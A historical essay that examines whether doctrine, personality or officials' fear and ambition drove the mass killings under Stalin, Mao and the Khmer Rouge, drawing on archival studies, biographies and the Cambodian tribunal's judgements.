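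Simon Sebag Montefiore's *Stalin: The Court of the Red Tsar* (2003) portrays the dictator among his friends and relatives, many of whom he destroyed. He had two of his brothers-in-law shot. According to a well-known story, Karl Pauker, the chief of his bodyguard, entertained him at dinner by imitating the old Bolshevik Grigory Zinoviev begging for his life before his execution, and Stalin laughed until he could take no more. If true, this would be good evidence of sadism, but the story comes from Alexander Orlov, a defector from the secret police who was in Spain at the time.

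Stalin's notes about beatings are authentic, but most of them have a purpose. He wanted one official beaten "for not naming the Polish agents for each region", believing, or claiming to believe, that the man was hiding names. The evidence that Stalin was callous, vindictive and extremely suspicious is very strong. Callousness and vindictiveness belong to the dark tetrad, but suspicion, which probably did the most to widen the killing, does not. Stalin could have been malevolent and paranoid without taking pleasure in pain.

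### What he said in private

Few biographers now share the view of Leon Trotsky, Stalin's defeated rival, that Stalin was an uneducated cynic. *The Leader and the System*, a review of the biographies by Khlevniuk and Stephen Kotkin, notes that both treat Stalin as a member of the party intelligentsia, and Kotkin writes that he "devoured books" to change the world. In *Paradoxes of Power* (2014) and *Waiting for Hitler* (2017), Kotkin argues for the importance of doctrine on the grounds that Stalin used the same Marxist language in private as in public. *Joseph Stalin and the Left*, a reader's reflections on the biography, describes Kotkin's Stalin as always working within a Marxist-Leninist framework.

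A secret instruction to Ezhov from January 1938 shows how Stalin reasoned. He demanded to know what the NKVD had done about the Socialist Revolutionaries, a rival party the Bolsheviks crushed in the early 1920s. He put the word "former" in quotation marks, as if nobody could really leave such a party, and recalled that its members had sabotaged the oil industry in Baku. He had no one to persuade, since Ezhov would have carried out the order without being given a reason.

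Marxism-Leninism supplied two premises for the terror. The first was that people's class background determined their loyalty. Gregory observes that Order 00447 allowed the NKVD to arrest former kulaks who had already served their sentences, because the regime considered them dangerous for who they were, whatever they had done since. The second was that sabotage was inevitable. Stalin had argued since 1928 that defeated classes would fight harder as socialism came closer. By this reasoning, a mine explosion or a derailed train was evidence of enemies, and so was a period of calm, because clever enemies would wait before acting.

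Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Just like that*, her review of Kotkin, warns against trusting these papers too far. Stalin often misled people in public, and he arranged his personal archive so carefully that she calls it "a work of art". This is a good reason to doubt any single document, but a weaker reason to doubt thousands of working notes to policemen, many of which incriminate him.

Doctrine also doesn't explain why the regime targeted some of its victims. Marxists are supposed to be internationalists, yet the NKVD arrested people for being Polish or having Polish contacts, and it killed nearly all the leading Polish communists who had taken refuge in Moscow. Sobolev, a party secretary in Siberia, reportedly told his subordinates to "stop playing internationalism" and exterminate the foreign nationalities like mad dogs. In these national operations, the regime seems to have put security before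 doctrine.

### Fear of war

Many historians now think Stalin was preparing for an invasion. Japan had occupied Manchuria, on the Soviet border, and in November 1936 it signed a pact with Germany against the Communist International. Spain had been in a civil war since July. A general on Franco's side boasted that, besides the four columns marching on Madrid, he had a fifth inside the city. Khlevniuk shows that Soviet leaders soon began using the phrase "fifth column". Stalin blamed traitors at headquarters for the Spanish Republic's defeats, and in June 1937 he told his military council that Soviet conspirators wanted "to turn the USSR into another Spain".

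James Harris argues in *The Great Fear* (2017) that the leadership had for years received inflated intelligence about foreign plots. Its agents looked for conspiracies because their superiors expected them, so their reports confirmed what the superiors already thought. Stalin's colleagues held to this view long after it could benefit them. In old age his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov still maintained that the terror of 1937 had been necessary and had spared the country a fifth column during the war. Molotov was justifying his own crimes, but he could have blamed Stalin for them instead.

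Elections gave Stalin a further practical motive. The 1936 constitution had restored the vote to former kulaks and priests. The first election under it fell on 12 December 1937, and the operation under Order 00447 was due to end about a week earlier. Jansen and Petrov think the timing was deliberate, since regional leaders had been warning that class enemies would exploit the vote.

Neither motive is purely strategic. Any government in Moscow might have worried about Germans in its arms factories. It took Marxism-Leninism to see a military danger in village priests and in peasants who had once employed a labourer. When an NKVD chief asked what to do with prisoners over seventy, Ezhov told him to shoot them, according to the chief's later testimony. Fear of a fifth column does not have to lead to executions either. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent,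 which was unjust, but it did not line them up and shoot them. The threat from abroad was real, and doctrine told Stalin who would help the invader. (Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, builds a general theory on this mixture of ideology and security.)

### Did the army purge harm Stalin?

In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders to death. Over the next two years the army dismissed roughly 35,000 officers, and later had to reinstate about 11,000 of them. Leader Maynard writes that the purge left the Red Army "desperately weakened" when Germany invaded in 1941, and The Conversation's *What Stalin's Great Terror can tell us about Russia today* makes a similar judgement about the terror as a whole.

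Khlevniuk writes that the purge also slowed industrial growth, as managers disappeared and engineers grew afraid to propose anything new. But historians can easily exaggerate the purge's role in the defeats of 1941. The army had more than tripled in size since 1937 and would have lacked experienced officers anyway, and Stalin had also ignored repeated warnings of the German attack.

Stalin's purge of the army may have made him safer even as it weakened the country. Because generals commanded troops, they were almost the only people who could have overthrown him. When the Germans destroyed whole Soviet armies within weeks in 1941, no officer moved against him.

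Stalin's actions in the Far East in 1938 are harder to explain as prudence. Soviet forces performed badly against the Japanese at Lake Khasan that summer, partly because of earlier arrests. Stalin blamed treachery and extended the purge to the commander, Marshal Vasily Bliukher, who was arrested and died in prison after torture.

Whitewood interprets the army purge as an attack on a fifth column that Stalin believed existed. *Whitewashing the Great Terror*, a hostile review in Quarterly Review, defends Conquest's older view that Stalin's paranoia caused the purge. The two explanations overlap, since a paranoid man can sincerely believe in a plot. Both imply that Stalin misjudged the danger, and either could be true even if he took no pleasure in the killing.

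### Before and after Stalin

Soviet terror began under Vladimir Lenin, before Stalin came to power. In August 1918, during the civil war, Lenin told officials in the province of Penza to hang at least a hundred kulaks in public. A decree that September ordered the secret police to take merchants, priests and officers hostage. Gregory traces the troikas to the same period. Estimates of executions under Lenin range from tens of thousands to well over a hundred thousand. A doctrine of class enemies, a civil war and a leader other than Stalin were enough to produce mass killing.

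Stalin's personality makes the clearest difference in how he treated other party members. Lenin argued with his opponents within the party, outvoted them and sometimes expelled them, but he did not kill them. Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934.

The steepest fall in executions came while Stalin was still alive. Soviet archives record 328,618 death sentences for political crimes in 1938 and fewer than 3,000 in 1939. Mass shooting returned in the spring of 1940, when the NKVD killed nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, but Stalin never repeated anything on the scale of 1937. According to Ducoulombier's *La Grande Terreur* (2009), the terror stopped as it had started, by a secret order from Stalin and his closest associates. His doctrine and temperament had hardly changed by then, so neither can explain the timing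 without also considering his calculations about war, elections and the damage already done.

Arrests, torture and smaller numbers of executions continued until Stalin died in March 1953. His successors quickly dismantled much of the system. Within a month they had released the first of about 1.2 million prisoners under an amnesty, dropped a case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors whom Stalin had accused of murdering Soviet leaders, and forbidden torture. They shot Lavrenty Beria, who had succeeded Ezhov, and several of his police colleagues. After that, politicians who lost a struggle for power usually survived. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia in 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev, who had removed him, received a pension after his own removal in 1964.

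Stalin's successors had taken part in the terror. As Moscow party leader, Khrushchev reported in July 1937 that 8,500 people there qualified for execution, and Molotov signed execution lists with Stalin. After 1953 they belonged to the same party and professed the same doctrine, but they did not start another mass killing at home. Stalin's presence was therefore probably necessary for terror on the scale of 1937.

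The end of mass terror after Stalin's death does not show that doctrine was unimportant. His successors had other reasons to stop, because each could have been the next victim and they governed a safer country, which had won the war and owned nuclear weapons. They also changed the doctrine. In his secret speech of 1956, Khrushchev rejected the idea that class struggle sharpens as socialism advances, along with the label "enemy of the people", which had made proof unnecessary. Both versions were Marxist-Leninist, but only Stalin's gave the police a reason to find more enemies every year. Stalin had the authority to decide what the doctrine meant, so his suspicions could become part of it.

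### Leader, officials and interrogators

Stalin was probably both a committed Marxist-Leninist and a malevolent man. He took his categories of enemy from doctrine, and he was suspicious enough to believe that the people in them were plotting together. He was also ruthless enough to have people shot on the chance that some were guilty. In June 1937 he said that reports from citizens would be worthwhile even if only 5 per cent were true. Sadism adds little to this explanation, and the evidence that he was sadistic is poor.

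Fear and ambition explain more of the regional officials' behavior. One NKVD chief, Sergei Mironov, testified that Ezhov had threatened colleagues who were slow to make arrests. Another, Alexander Uspensky, recalled colleagues trying to outdo one another with huge figures. Both men were under arrest when they said this and had reason to shift the blame, but their accounts are compatible, because a man might inflate his quota out of fear. An officer in Western Siberia recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when he and his colleagues heard that their province ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies.

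Ezhov seemed more of a fanatic than most of his subordinates. Khrushchev claimed that he once noticed blood on Ezhov's clothes, and that Ezhov told him with some excitement that one could be proud of the blood of enemies of the revolution. The story reached print third-hand. Two prison officials separately testified that Ezhov beat prisoners himself. In his case, conviction and cruelty are impossible to separate.

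Gregory doubts that ordinary interrogators believed in the plots, because they knew how they had obtained the confessions. This agrees with Solzhenitsyn's portrait of them. But Gregory may underestimate how people can keep believing something while faking the evidence for it. One investigator later explained that if Ezhov had ordered an arrest, he and his colleagues were convinced of the prisoner's guilt even without evidence, and then used every possible means to get a confession. Others simply had quotas to meet. Many got drunk before they carried out the shootings, which suggests they found the work hard to bear.

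## Doctrine, personality and careers in Mao's famine and Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party to victory in a civil war in 1949 and dominated the People's Republic of China until he died in September 1976. His policies probably caused more deaths than Stalin's. But most of the victims starved in a famine that nobody had planned, so motives that explain executions may not explain most of these deaths.

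### Three kinds of death

From the late 1940s, party work teams went from village to village assigning each family a class, such as "landlord" or "poor peasant". They encouraged the poor to denounce landlords at mass meetings, where crowds beat some of them to death and tribunals condemned others. In 1950 the party also began a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries", mainly former officials of the defeated Nationalist government, secret societies and religious sects. In both campaigns the leadership wanted people killed and specified which kinds of people. For the second, Mao proposed a rate of about one execution per thousand people, and later told regions that had exceeded it to slow down. An internal report of 1954 counted some 712,000 executions in this campaign, and the historian Yang Kuisong thinks the true number was higher. Nobody kept a national count of deaths in land reform,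 so historians generalise from the villages they know about. Their estimates run from a few hundred thousand to several million, and many settle on one to two million.

Demographers' estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959–61, beyond the number expected in ordinary years, range from 18 to 32.5 million, according to Ó Gráda's *Great Leap into Famine* (2011). The historian Frank Dikötter puts the toll at 45 million or more in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). He took the highest of the demographers' figures and added half, because party archives recorded more deaths than the published local histories. Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter's assumed normal death rate of 10 per thousand is implausibly low for such a poor country. In a population of about 650 million, raising the normal rate by one per thousand lowers the famine's toll by 650,000 deaths a year.

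Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 against supposed capitalists inside the party. The sociologist Andrew Walder estimates that it killed 1.6 million people, Stanford News (2019) reports. He used more than 2,200 annals, the local histories that Chinese counties and cities began publishing in the 1980s. The annals record only about 260,000 deaths, according to his project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. The remaining five-sixths or so of his estimate is a correction for deaths that local historians left out, so a different assumption about the missing deaths would change the total a great deal. *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (Walder and Su, 2003) had already noted that shorter annals report fewer casualties. After adjusting for this, it estimated 750,000 to 1.5 million deaths in rural China alone.

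### From false harvests to famine

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake Britain within fifteen years. He thought enough people working with enough enthusiasm could do it without waiting for machines or experts. The party merged farms into huge communes with shared canteens, sent millions of peasants to build dams or smelt iron in backyard furnaces, and made those who stayed plant seedlings so close together that many of the seedlings died.

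Officials had just learned how dangerous it was to express doubts. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the party, and then, surprised by how much he received, had nearly half a million people branded as "rightists". *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) describes how local leaders then competed to announce record harvests, which the party newspaper celebrated. The national grain harvest was overstated by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959.

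The false reports led to hunger because the state based its grain quotas on them. It claimed 80 to 90 per cent of the grain left after local needs. Suppose a commune needed 800 tonnes and harvested 1,000. At 85 per cent, the state would take 170 of the 200 surplus tonnes and leave 830. If the commune's leaders reported 1,800 tonnes, the state would demand 850 and leave only 150. Collectors did not get that much, but between 1957 and 1959 the state's take rose by 40 per cent while the harvest fell by 13 per cent. When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused peasants of hiding it, searched their homes and cut off their rations.

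The leadership had a chance to stop the Leap in July 1959, when it met at Lushan. Mao had been criticising the Leap's excesses for months. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements before blaming its failures on exaggeration and "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". According to Ó Gráda, Peng was protesting less about the famine than about the follies of the first year. Mao had the letter printed and distributed, and accused Peng of leading an anti-party group. He said that if the army sided with Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one. Lin Biao, a marshal loyal to Mao, replaced Peng as defence minister.

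The purge then spread down through the bureaucracy. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013), a review of a collection of archive documents, reports that the party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and that in 1961 it emerged that 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. In Shizhu county in Sichuan, a commune secretary announced that any official who did not take part in beatings was a rightist. Between 20 and 50 per cent of people in different parts of his commune died. In the procurement season after Lushan, the state seized 39.7 per cent of the national crop, more than ever before, and sold only some of it back to the countryside. The official death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960.

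Historians disagree about how much the weather contributed to the famine. Ó Gráda cites a study by the economist Y. Y. Kueh, who blamed droughts and floods for most of the harvest shortfall in 1960 and 1961 but thought the Leap would have caused an agricultural depression even without them. China was also among the poorest countries in the world, so its people had little to fall back on when policy failed.

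### What Mao knew

Mao heard about the starvation early. In October 1958 he expressed concern that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan, and in the spring of 1959 he worried about 25.2 million people at risk. Bernstein shows in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) that Mao even recognised one of the causes in late 1958, when he said that officials were working peasants to exhaustion because they feared the rightist label. Less than a year later, after Lushan, he began a new campaign against rightists and promoted it into the spring of 1960.

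It is less certain that Mao knew how many people were dying that winter. Local officials intercepted letters addressed to him. One county party secretary in Guizhou had the police hold back a hundred of them, and an official who had written to Mao about mass starvation ended up doing hard labour. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, doubted that Mao really knew what was going on. Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful man in the country, grasped the scale of the disaster only when he visited his home village in 1961. In October 1960 Mao received a report from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where 1.05 million people, 14 per cent of the population, had died of hunger and violence. The report visibly shook him, and over the following months he accepted concessions to the peasants and the transfer of workers from industry to farming.

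Ó Gráda calls this reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance, as distinct from deliberate starvation. Bernstein judges Mao more harshly, and his article supports that judgment. By the time of the Lushan conference, Mao had seen what such a campaign did to peasants, and he punished the man who reminded him of it. If he did not know about the worst months, he was largely to blame for that.

### Mao in his biographies

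Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, in *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), portray Mao as a man with few convictions who wanted power and liked violence. In 1927 he toured the Hunan countryside, where peasants were parading and beating landlords, and wrote enthusiastically about what he saw. Chang and Halliday detect an enjoyment that "verged on sadism" and came before his Leninist ideas about violence. They also cite notes he made as a student, in which he denied having duties to anyone but himself. In their account, he knowingly let millions starve.

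Many specialists distrust the book. The political scientist Andrew Nathan complained in 2005 that many of its discoveries rest on sources nobody can check, and that some are false. The evidence of Mao's early sadism is particularly weak. He wrote his report on Hunan to persuade a hesitant party to back the peasants, so it is weak evidence of what he privately enjoyed, and the student notes are comments he made as a young man on a German philosopher.

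Li Zhisui was Mao's doctor for more than twenty years and thought him incapable of affection. His memoir, *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994), describes a show in Shanghai at which a child acrobat fell and was badly hurt. The audience was horrified, but Mao went on talking and laughing, and as far as Li knew he never asked what had happened to the child. Li also recalls that Mao gave up meat during the famine. The story of the acrobat depends on Li's word alone. He had burned his diaries in 1966 and rewrote his recollections decades later, and three of Mao's other former staff published a rebuttal.

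In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, a newspaper article based on his book, Dikötter (2010) argues that Mao knew people were starving and pressed for more grain anyway. The New York Review of Books praised his archival work as first-class. Other reviewers object to his portrait of Mao. The writer Xujun Eberlein, in a review quoted on the blog The Peking Duck, says Dikötter turns Mao into "one of history's most sadistic tyrants" without considering the complexity of Mao's behaviour.

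Much of this dispute concerns Mao's remark, at a party meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, that when food was short it was better to "let half the people die" so that the others could eat their fill. Dikötter quotes it as evidence that Mao accepted mass death. Bernstein takes it as hyperbole, like Mao's casual talk of losing half the population in a nuclear war, though he suspects that some subordinates took it literally. The historian Anthony Garnaut argued in 2013 that Mao was speaking figuratively about industrial projects, half of which he wanted to cancel so that the other half could get enough steel. Garnaut's interpretation fits the concern Mao showed for the hungry that spring. At the same meeting, however, Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain. He based that limit on the risk of revolt and did not mention how much people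 needed to eat.

### Mobilisation and class struggle

Mao expected more from mass mobilisation than most communist leaders did. His peasant armies had beaten better-equipped opponents, and he thought organised peasants could overcome a shortage of machinery in the same way. This belief made him credulous. In August 1958 he visited Xushui, a county that had promised enormous harvests, and asked its leaders how they would eat so much grain.

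Mao also believed that class struggle continued under socialism, even inside the party. Someone who believes this will tend to blame enemies for a grain shortage. In February 1959 Mao endorsed a report from Guangdong claiming that peasants were hiding plenty of grain. After the news from Xinyang, he blamed class enemies among the lower officials. He used this language in internal documents as well as in public, which suggests that he believed it, although blaming enemies also spared him from blaming himself.

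Doctrine explains the start of the Great Leap Forward better than its revival. Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping, whose temperaments were very different from Mao's, supported the Leap enthusiastically in 1958, so believing in it did not require a peculiar personality. By July 1959 Mao had evidence that the Leap was failing, but he revived it anyway. Bernstein thinks he ignored the evidence to pursue his ideological and economic goals. But Peng Dehuai had also challenged Mao in front of his colleagues, and pride or fear for his position may have mattered as much.

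Belief and resentment are just as hard to separate in the Cultural Revolution. Mao feared that the Chinese party would abandon revolution, as he thought the Soviet party had done under Khrushchev. In 1962 Liu had told thousands of officials that the famine was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Mao later made him the chief target of the campaign against "capitalist roaders", and Liu died in custody in 1969 without proper medical care. But Mao was less consistently vengeful than Stalin. He sent Deng to work in a tractor factory but brought him back to government in 1973.

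### Ambition and fear among officials

The famine's severity varied widely between provinces, which neither Mao's character nor his doctrine can explain. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 54 in Sichuan, but 12.3 in Shaanxi. Ó Gráda found that differences in harvests and income accounted for about half of the variation. Several researchers have tried to explain the rest by the behaviour of officials.

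*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provincial leaders by their rank on the party's Central Committee. Full members had reached the top of their careers, because the next step was the Politburo, a group of about twenty people. *Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011), which summarises the study, explains that most Politburo members were founders of the party or veterans of its guerrilla wars, and almost nobody else could join them. Alternate members could still hope to become full members, which gave them more reason to impress Mao. Kung and Chen found that provinces run by alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher and about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

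These numbers are no longer safe to rely on. In 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review* published a warning, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), that errors in the article may make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) had used a different design, comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership and assuming they were otherwise alike. The procurement gap between these leaders was three times the average gap between the two ranks. This fits the theory, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line.

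He and Wu studied fear instead of ambition, with far more cases. They compared the number of people purged as rightists in 1957 in about 1,400 counties with grain extraction and deaths there during the Leap. They counted a county as over-extracted if the state left it less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, roughly a subsistence ration. A county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be over-extracted than one with 55. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand instead of 26. That difference is small compared with the overall rise from a normal rate of between 10 and 13. But a comparison between counties cannot measure the effect of the fear that officials everywhere shared after 1957, which may have done more harm than the local differences.

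Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, also gives local officials a large role in the famine. He agrees that zealotry at the centre cost many lives and that the weather mattered little in Sichuan, but rejects the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership. Officials had some choice in how they carried out orders, but Mao had created the system that made moderation dangerous for them.

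### Who killed in the Cultural Revolution

The best-known perpetrators of the Cultural Revolution are the Red Guards, students who attacked teachers, writers and people from "bad" class backgrounds. By the official count, they killed 1,772 people in Beijing in August and September 1966. Mao had publicly endorsed them, and the police had orders not to interfere.

The authorities killed far more people than the Red Guards and other rebels did. Walder, in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014), estimated from 2,213 annals that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died, the great majority through repression by the authorities. In early 1967 junior officials and rebel groups seized power from the party leaders above them, and rival factions then fought each other, often with army weapons. From 1968 new committees dominated by soldiers restored order and hunted for hidden enemies.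 In Inner Mongolia more than 16,000 people died, according to official figures, in a search for members of a separatist party that no longer existed.

Local governments compiled the annals and had more reason to hide official killings than to exaggerate them, so Walder's conclusion about who was responsible is probably sound. The annals are less useful for establishing motives, since an officer might have killed from conviction or to prove his loyalty.

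In Dao county, Hunan, doctrine determined who was in danger. Over two months in 1967, local officials and militiamen killed more than 4,000 people there, including children, most of them from families that the party had classed as landlords or rich peasants some fifteen years earlier. These families had already lost their land and power, but party doctrine still marked them as enemies. Mao had not ordered the massacre, and the army eventually stopped it. The killers seem to have believed rumours of a counter-revolutionary plot, and some took their victims' property.

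### After Mao

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested four radical leaders, including Mao's widow. China kept Mao's doctrine for about two more years, and in February 1977 the party promised in its press to uphold whatever policies Mao had decided. Courts still executed some political offenders, but Hua did not start another mass killing. The result resembled what happened in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death.

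Deng, who became the country's most powerful figure at the end of 1978, changed the doctrine. The party stopped treating class struggle as its main task, removed the class labels from most former landlords, and rehabilitated nearly all the rightists of 1957. But it still used violence to stay in power. In June 1989 the army killed hundreds of protesters in Beijing, and perhaps many more.

The change after Mao's death in 1976 cannot show whether the danger came from his beliefs or his character, because China lost both at once. The famine had ended by 1962, and most of the Cultural Revolution's violence took place before 1971, according to a Tufts University case study of how it ended. Mao was alive both times, with much the same beliefs and temperament, so neither can explain the timing by itself. His death probably did remove the chance that he would start another campaign.

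### Indifference

Mao hated some of his victims, especially landlords and party rivals, and may have enjoyed humiliating a few of them. The peasants who starved, however, were mostly the poor in whose name he ruled, and he gained nothing from their deaths. He relented when the report from Xinyang arrived, which someone who hated them or enjoyed their suffering would have had no reason to do. But for more than a year after Lushan, he had promoted policies whose effects he had already seen, and had made little effort to find out how many people they were killing.

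Such indifference can come from temperament. If Li's story about the acrobat is true, Mao was unmoved by a child's injury when no policy or principle was at stake, which would be callousness rather than sadism.

Doctrine can also make people indifferent, even if they are not especially callous by nature. In Sichuan, a party secretary whose commune had lost 14.5 per cent of its people said that "a few dead is nothing". He said that about 30 per cent of the Soviet population had died to build socialism, and that death was inevitable under such a system.

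## The Khmer Rouge leaders' motives in the tribunal's record

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communists, admired Mao and wanted a "great leap forward" of their own. They took the capital, Phnom Penh, in April 1975 and ruled until the Vietnamese army drove them out in January 1979. Three decades later, a few Khmer Rouge leaders stood trial for their killings, as Stalin and Mao never did. Psychologists examined one of the defendants at length to find out how he had become a killer.

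### How the regime ruled and killed

Within days of their victory, Khmer Rouge soldiers marched some two million people, including hospital patients, out of Phnom Penh and into the countryside. The party abolished money, closed schools and temples, and merged villages into cooperatives where everyone worked and ate together. The *Judgement* (2010) of the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), the tribunal that later tried some of the leaders, describes how the party divided the population into "base people", who were peasants from areas it had held during the civil war, and "new people", who were townspeople and peasants who had lived under the old government until it fell. The party wanted to turn the new people into the kind of peasants it approved of. Its plan for 1977–80 required three tonnes of rice per hectare, more than twice the pre-war average. Local officials who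 fell short often handed over the rice anyway and let people starve, as officials in China had done.

Pol Pot, a former schoolteacher, led the party, and Nuon Chea was his deputy. They and a few colleagues on its Standing Committee hid behind the name Angkar, "the Organisation". Every office reported upwards, and the party forbade offices to communicate with each other. There were no courts. The party's word for killing an enemy was "smashing", and in March 1976 the Central Committee specified which bodies could order it. Soldiers had begun by shooting officers and officials of the defeated government. Later the leaders purged their own party, and in 1978 they turned on the whole East Zone, which bordered Vietnam, accusing its commanders of treason.

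Nobody knows exactly how many people died, partly because Cambodia held no full census between 1962 and 1998. The historian Michael Vickery estimated about 740,000 excess deaths in 1984, but most later estimates are much higher. Demographers working for the tribunal estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, about 800,000 of them violent. Hunger, disease and exhaustion caused most of the rest. The Irish Times' *Khmer Rouge Cambodia court rejects genocide appeal of last surviving leader* (2022) gives 1.5 to 2 million, and UN News (2022) puts the toll at nearly a quarter of the population.

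### The tribunal's cases

Cambodia and the United Nations agreed in 2003 to create the ECCC, a court with Cambodian and foreign judges. It could try only senior leaders and those most responsible for the crimes.

| Case | Defendants | Main subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch | The prison S-21 | 35 years in July 2010, raised to life in February 2012 |
| 002/01 | Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, the former head of state | Forced movement of people, including the evacuation of Phnom Penh | Life sentences in August 2014, upheld in November 2016 |
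| 002/02 | Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan | Genocide, forced marriage, purges, prisons and work sites | Life sentences in November 2018; Khieu Samphan lost his appeal in September 2022 |

Nuon Chea died in 2019, before the judges could rule on his second appeal. In 2022 they upheld Khieu Samphan's convictions for genocide and war crimes, and all but two of those for crimes against humanity, as Ciorciari (2023) reports in *Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan*. The tribunal prosecuted only two other people, the former foreign minister Ieng Sary, who died during his trial, and his wife Ieng Thirith, whom the judges found unfit to stand trial. Investigating judges charged four more former officials, but none came to trial. Pol Pot had died in 1998.

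The trials produced a great deal of evidence about one prison and the party's top leaders. The ECCC heard 185 people in Case 002/02 alone. But it never tried a regional leader or a village executioner, and Pol Pot, whose motives mattered most, died before the court was established.

### What the judges found about purpose

In Case 002/02 the prosecution accused the leaders of a joint criminal enterprise, which in international law means a common plan that makes its members responsible for the crimes committed under it. As the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement* (2018) sets out the charges, the plan was to carry out a rapid socialist revolution through a "great leap forward", and to defend the party against its enemies by whatever means necessary. The leaders were supposed to have pursued it through five policies:

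- moving people out of towns and between regions;
- setting up cooperatives and work sites;
- "re-educating" suspect people and killing enemies;
- targeting particular groups;
- controlling marriage.

The judges accepted that this common purpose existed. They treated the policies as criminal, but not socialist revolution itself. The leaders targeted the Cham (a Muslim minority), the Vietnamese, Buddhists and officials of the old government, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on the ECCC* (2022). Readiness to use any means is one feature of ideological fanaticism, but a finding about a shared plan does not establish how certain each leader was of the doctrine.

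To convict for genocide, the judges also had to find that the killers intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. They had to infer this intent mostly from a pattern of statements and killings. The regime had expelled most of Cambodia's Vietnamese to Vietnam in 1975 and 1976, and from 1977 it killed those who remained. The journalist Nayan Chanda had told the court in the Duch case about a directive of 1 April 1977 that ordered at least one district chief to hand over every ethnic Vietnamese in his district, along with Khmers who had Vietnamese connections. In April 1978 the party boasted in its magazine that not one seed of the Vietnamese remained in the country. Witnesses from two eastern provinces said that when the wife in a mixed family was Vietnamese, officials killed her and the children, but when the husband was, they killed only him.

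The regime banned the religion of the Cham, and after two Cham villages rebelled in 1975, it scattered many Cham among Khmer villages. Large-scale killings followed in 1977 and 1978. A former district secretary testified that her superiors had ordered her to purge the Cham. Survivors from the village of Trea said that guards asked captives whether they were Cham or Khmer and killed those who admitted to being Cham. Some women survived by lying. This shows that the guards selected victims for being Cham, whatever the individuals had done. But the guards probably did not care only about ancestry, since a denial could save a captive.

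In *Case 002/02*, the ECCC convicted only Nuon Chea of genocide against the Cham, on the basis of superior responsibility. Under this doctrine, a superior is guilty if he knew, or had reason to know, of his subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. He need not have shared their intent, so the verdict does not establish that Nuon Chea hated the Cham.

A court can find that a defendant intended a crime without knowing his motive. In 2001 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled in a genocide case that someone seeking profit or political advantage can still intend to destroy a group. A Khmer Rouge leader could likewise have intended to destroy the Vietnamese out of racial hatred or because he feared that they would help an invader.

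The word "genocide" is also little help in identifying which motive caused most of the deaths. The 1948 UN convention does not cover political groups or social classes, so the judges could not apply the term to the killing of former officials or "new people". By the figures in The Irish Times, about 20,000 of the dead were Vietnamese, at most 1.3 per cent of the total.

### Duch at S-21

Duch had taught mathematics, and former pupils told the court that he gave free lessons to poor children. He turned to communism as a young man, and the government imprisoned him from 1968 to 1970. During the civil war he ran a jungle prison called M-13. The party then made him deputy head of S-21, in a former school in Phnom Penh, and soon promoted him to head.

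S-21 mostly held people from the party's ranks and their families. Interrogators tortured them into confessing to espionage or treason and naming accomplices, whom the security services could then arrest. The Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *26 July 2010* lists electric shocks, waterboarding and the removal of fingernails among the methods. Duch read the confessions, wrote comments on them and passed them to his superiors. Guards eventually killed almost all the prisoners, including children and members of the prison's own staff. The judges counted at least 12,272 dead.

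The official rules at S-21 did not encourage sadism, though sadists would have had every opportunity there. In *Voices from S-21* (1999), the American historian David Chandler quotes instructions telling interrogators to hurt prisoners to get answers and break their will, not for fun or out of personal anger. Interrogators broke these rules, and one raped a prisoner. Still, the instructions present torture as a means to an end, much as the SS judges wanted their men to treat killing.

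Duch told the court that he had acted out of belief in the revolution, that he had obeyed orders, and that his superiors would have killed him if he had refused. The ECCC rejected this last claim as a defence. It accepted that he might have feared for his life towards the end, but noted that he could not cite any order he had disobeyed, and that he had willingly helped to run the system of terror that threatened him. He had worked "tirelessly" to make S-21 efficient, out of loyalty to his superiors and to the party's ideology. He seems to have remained committed after the regime fell, when he no longer had a superior at S-21 to fear.

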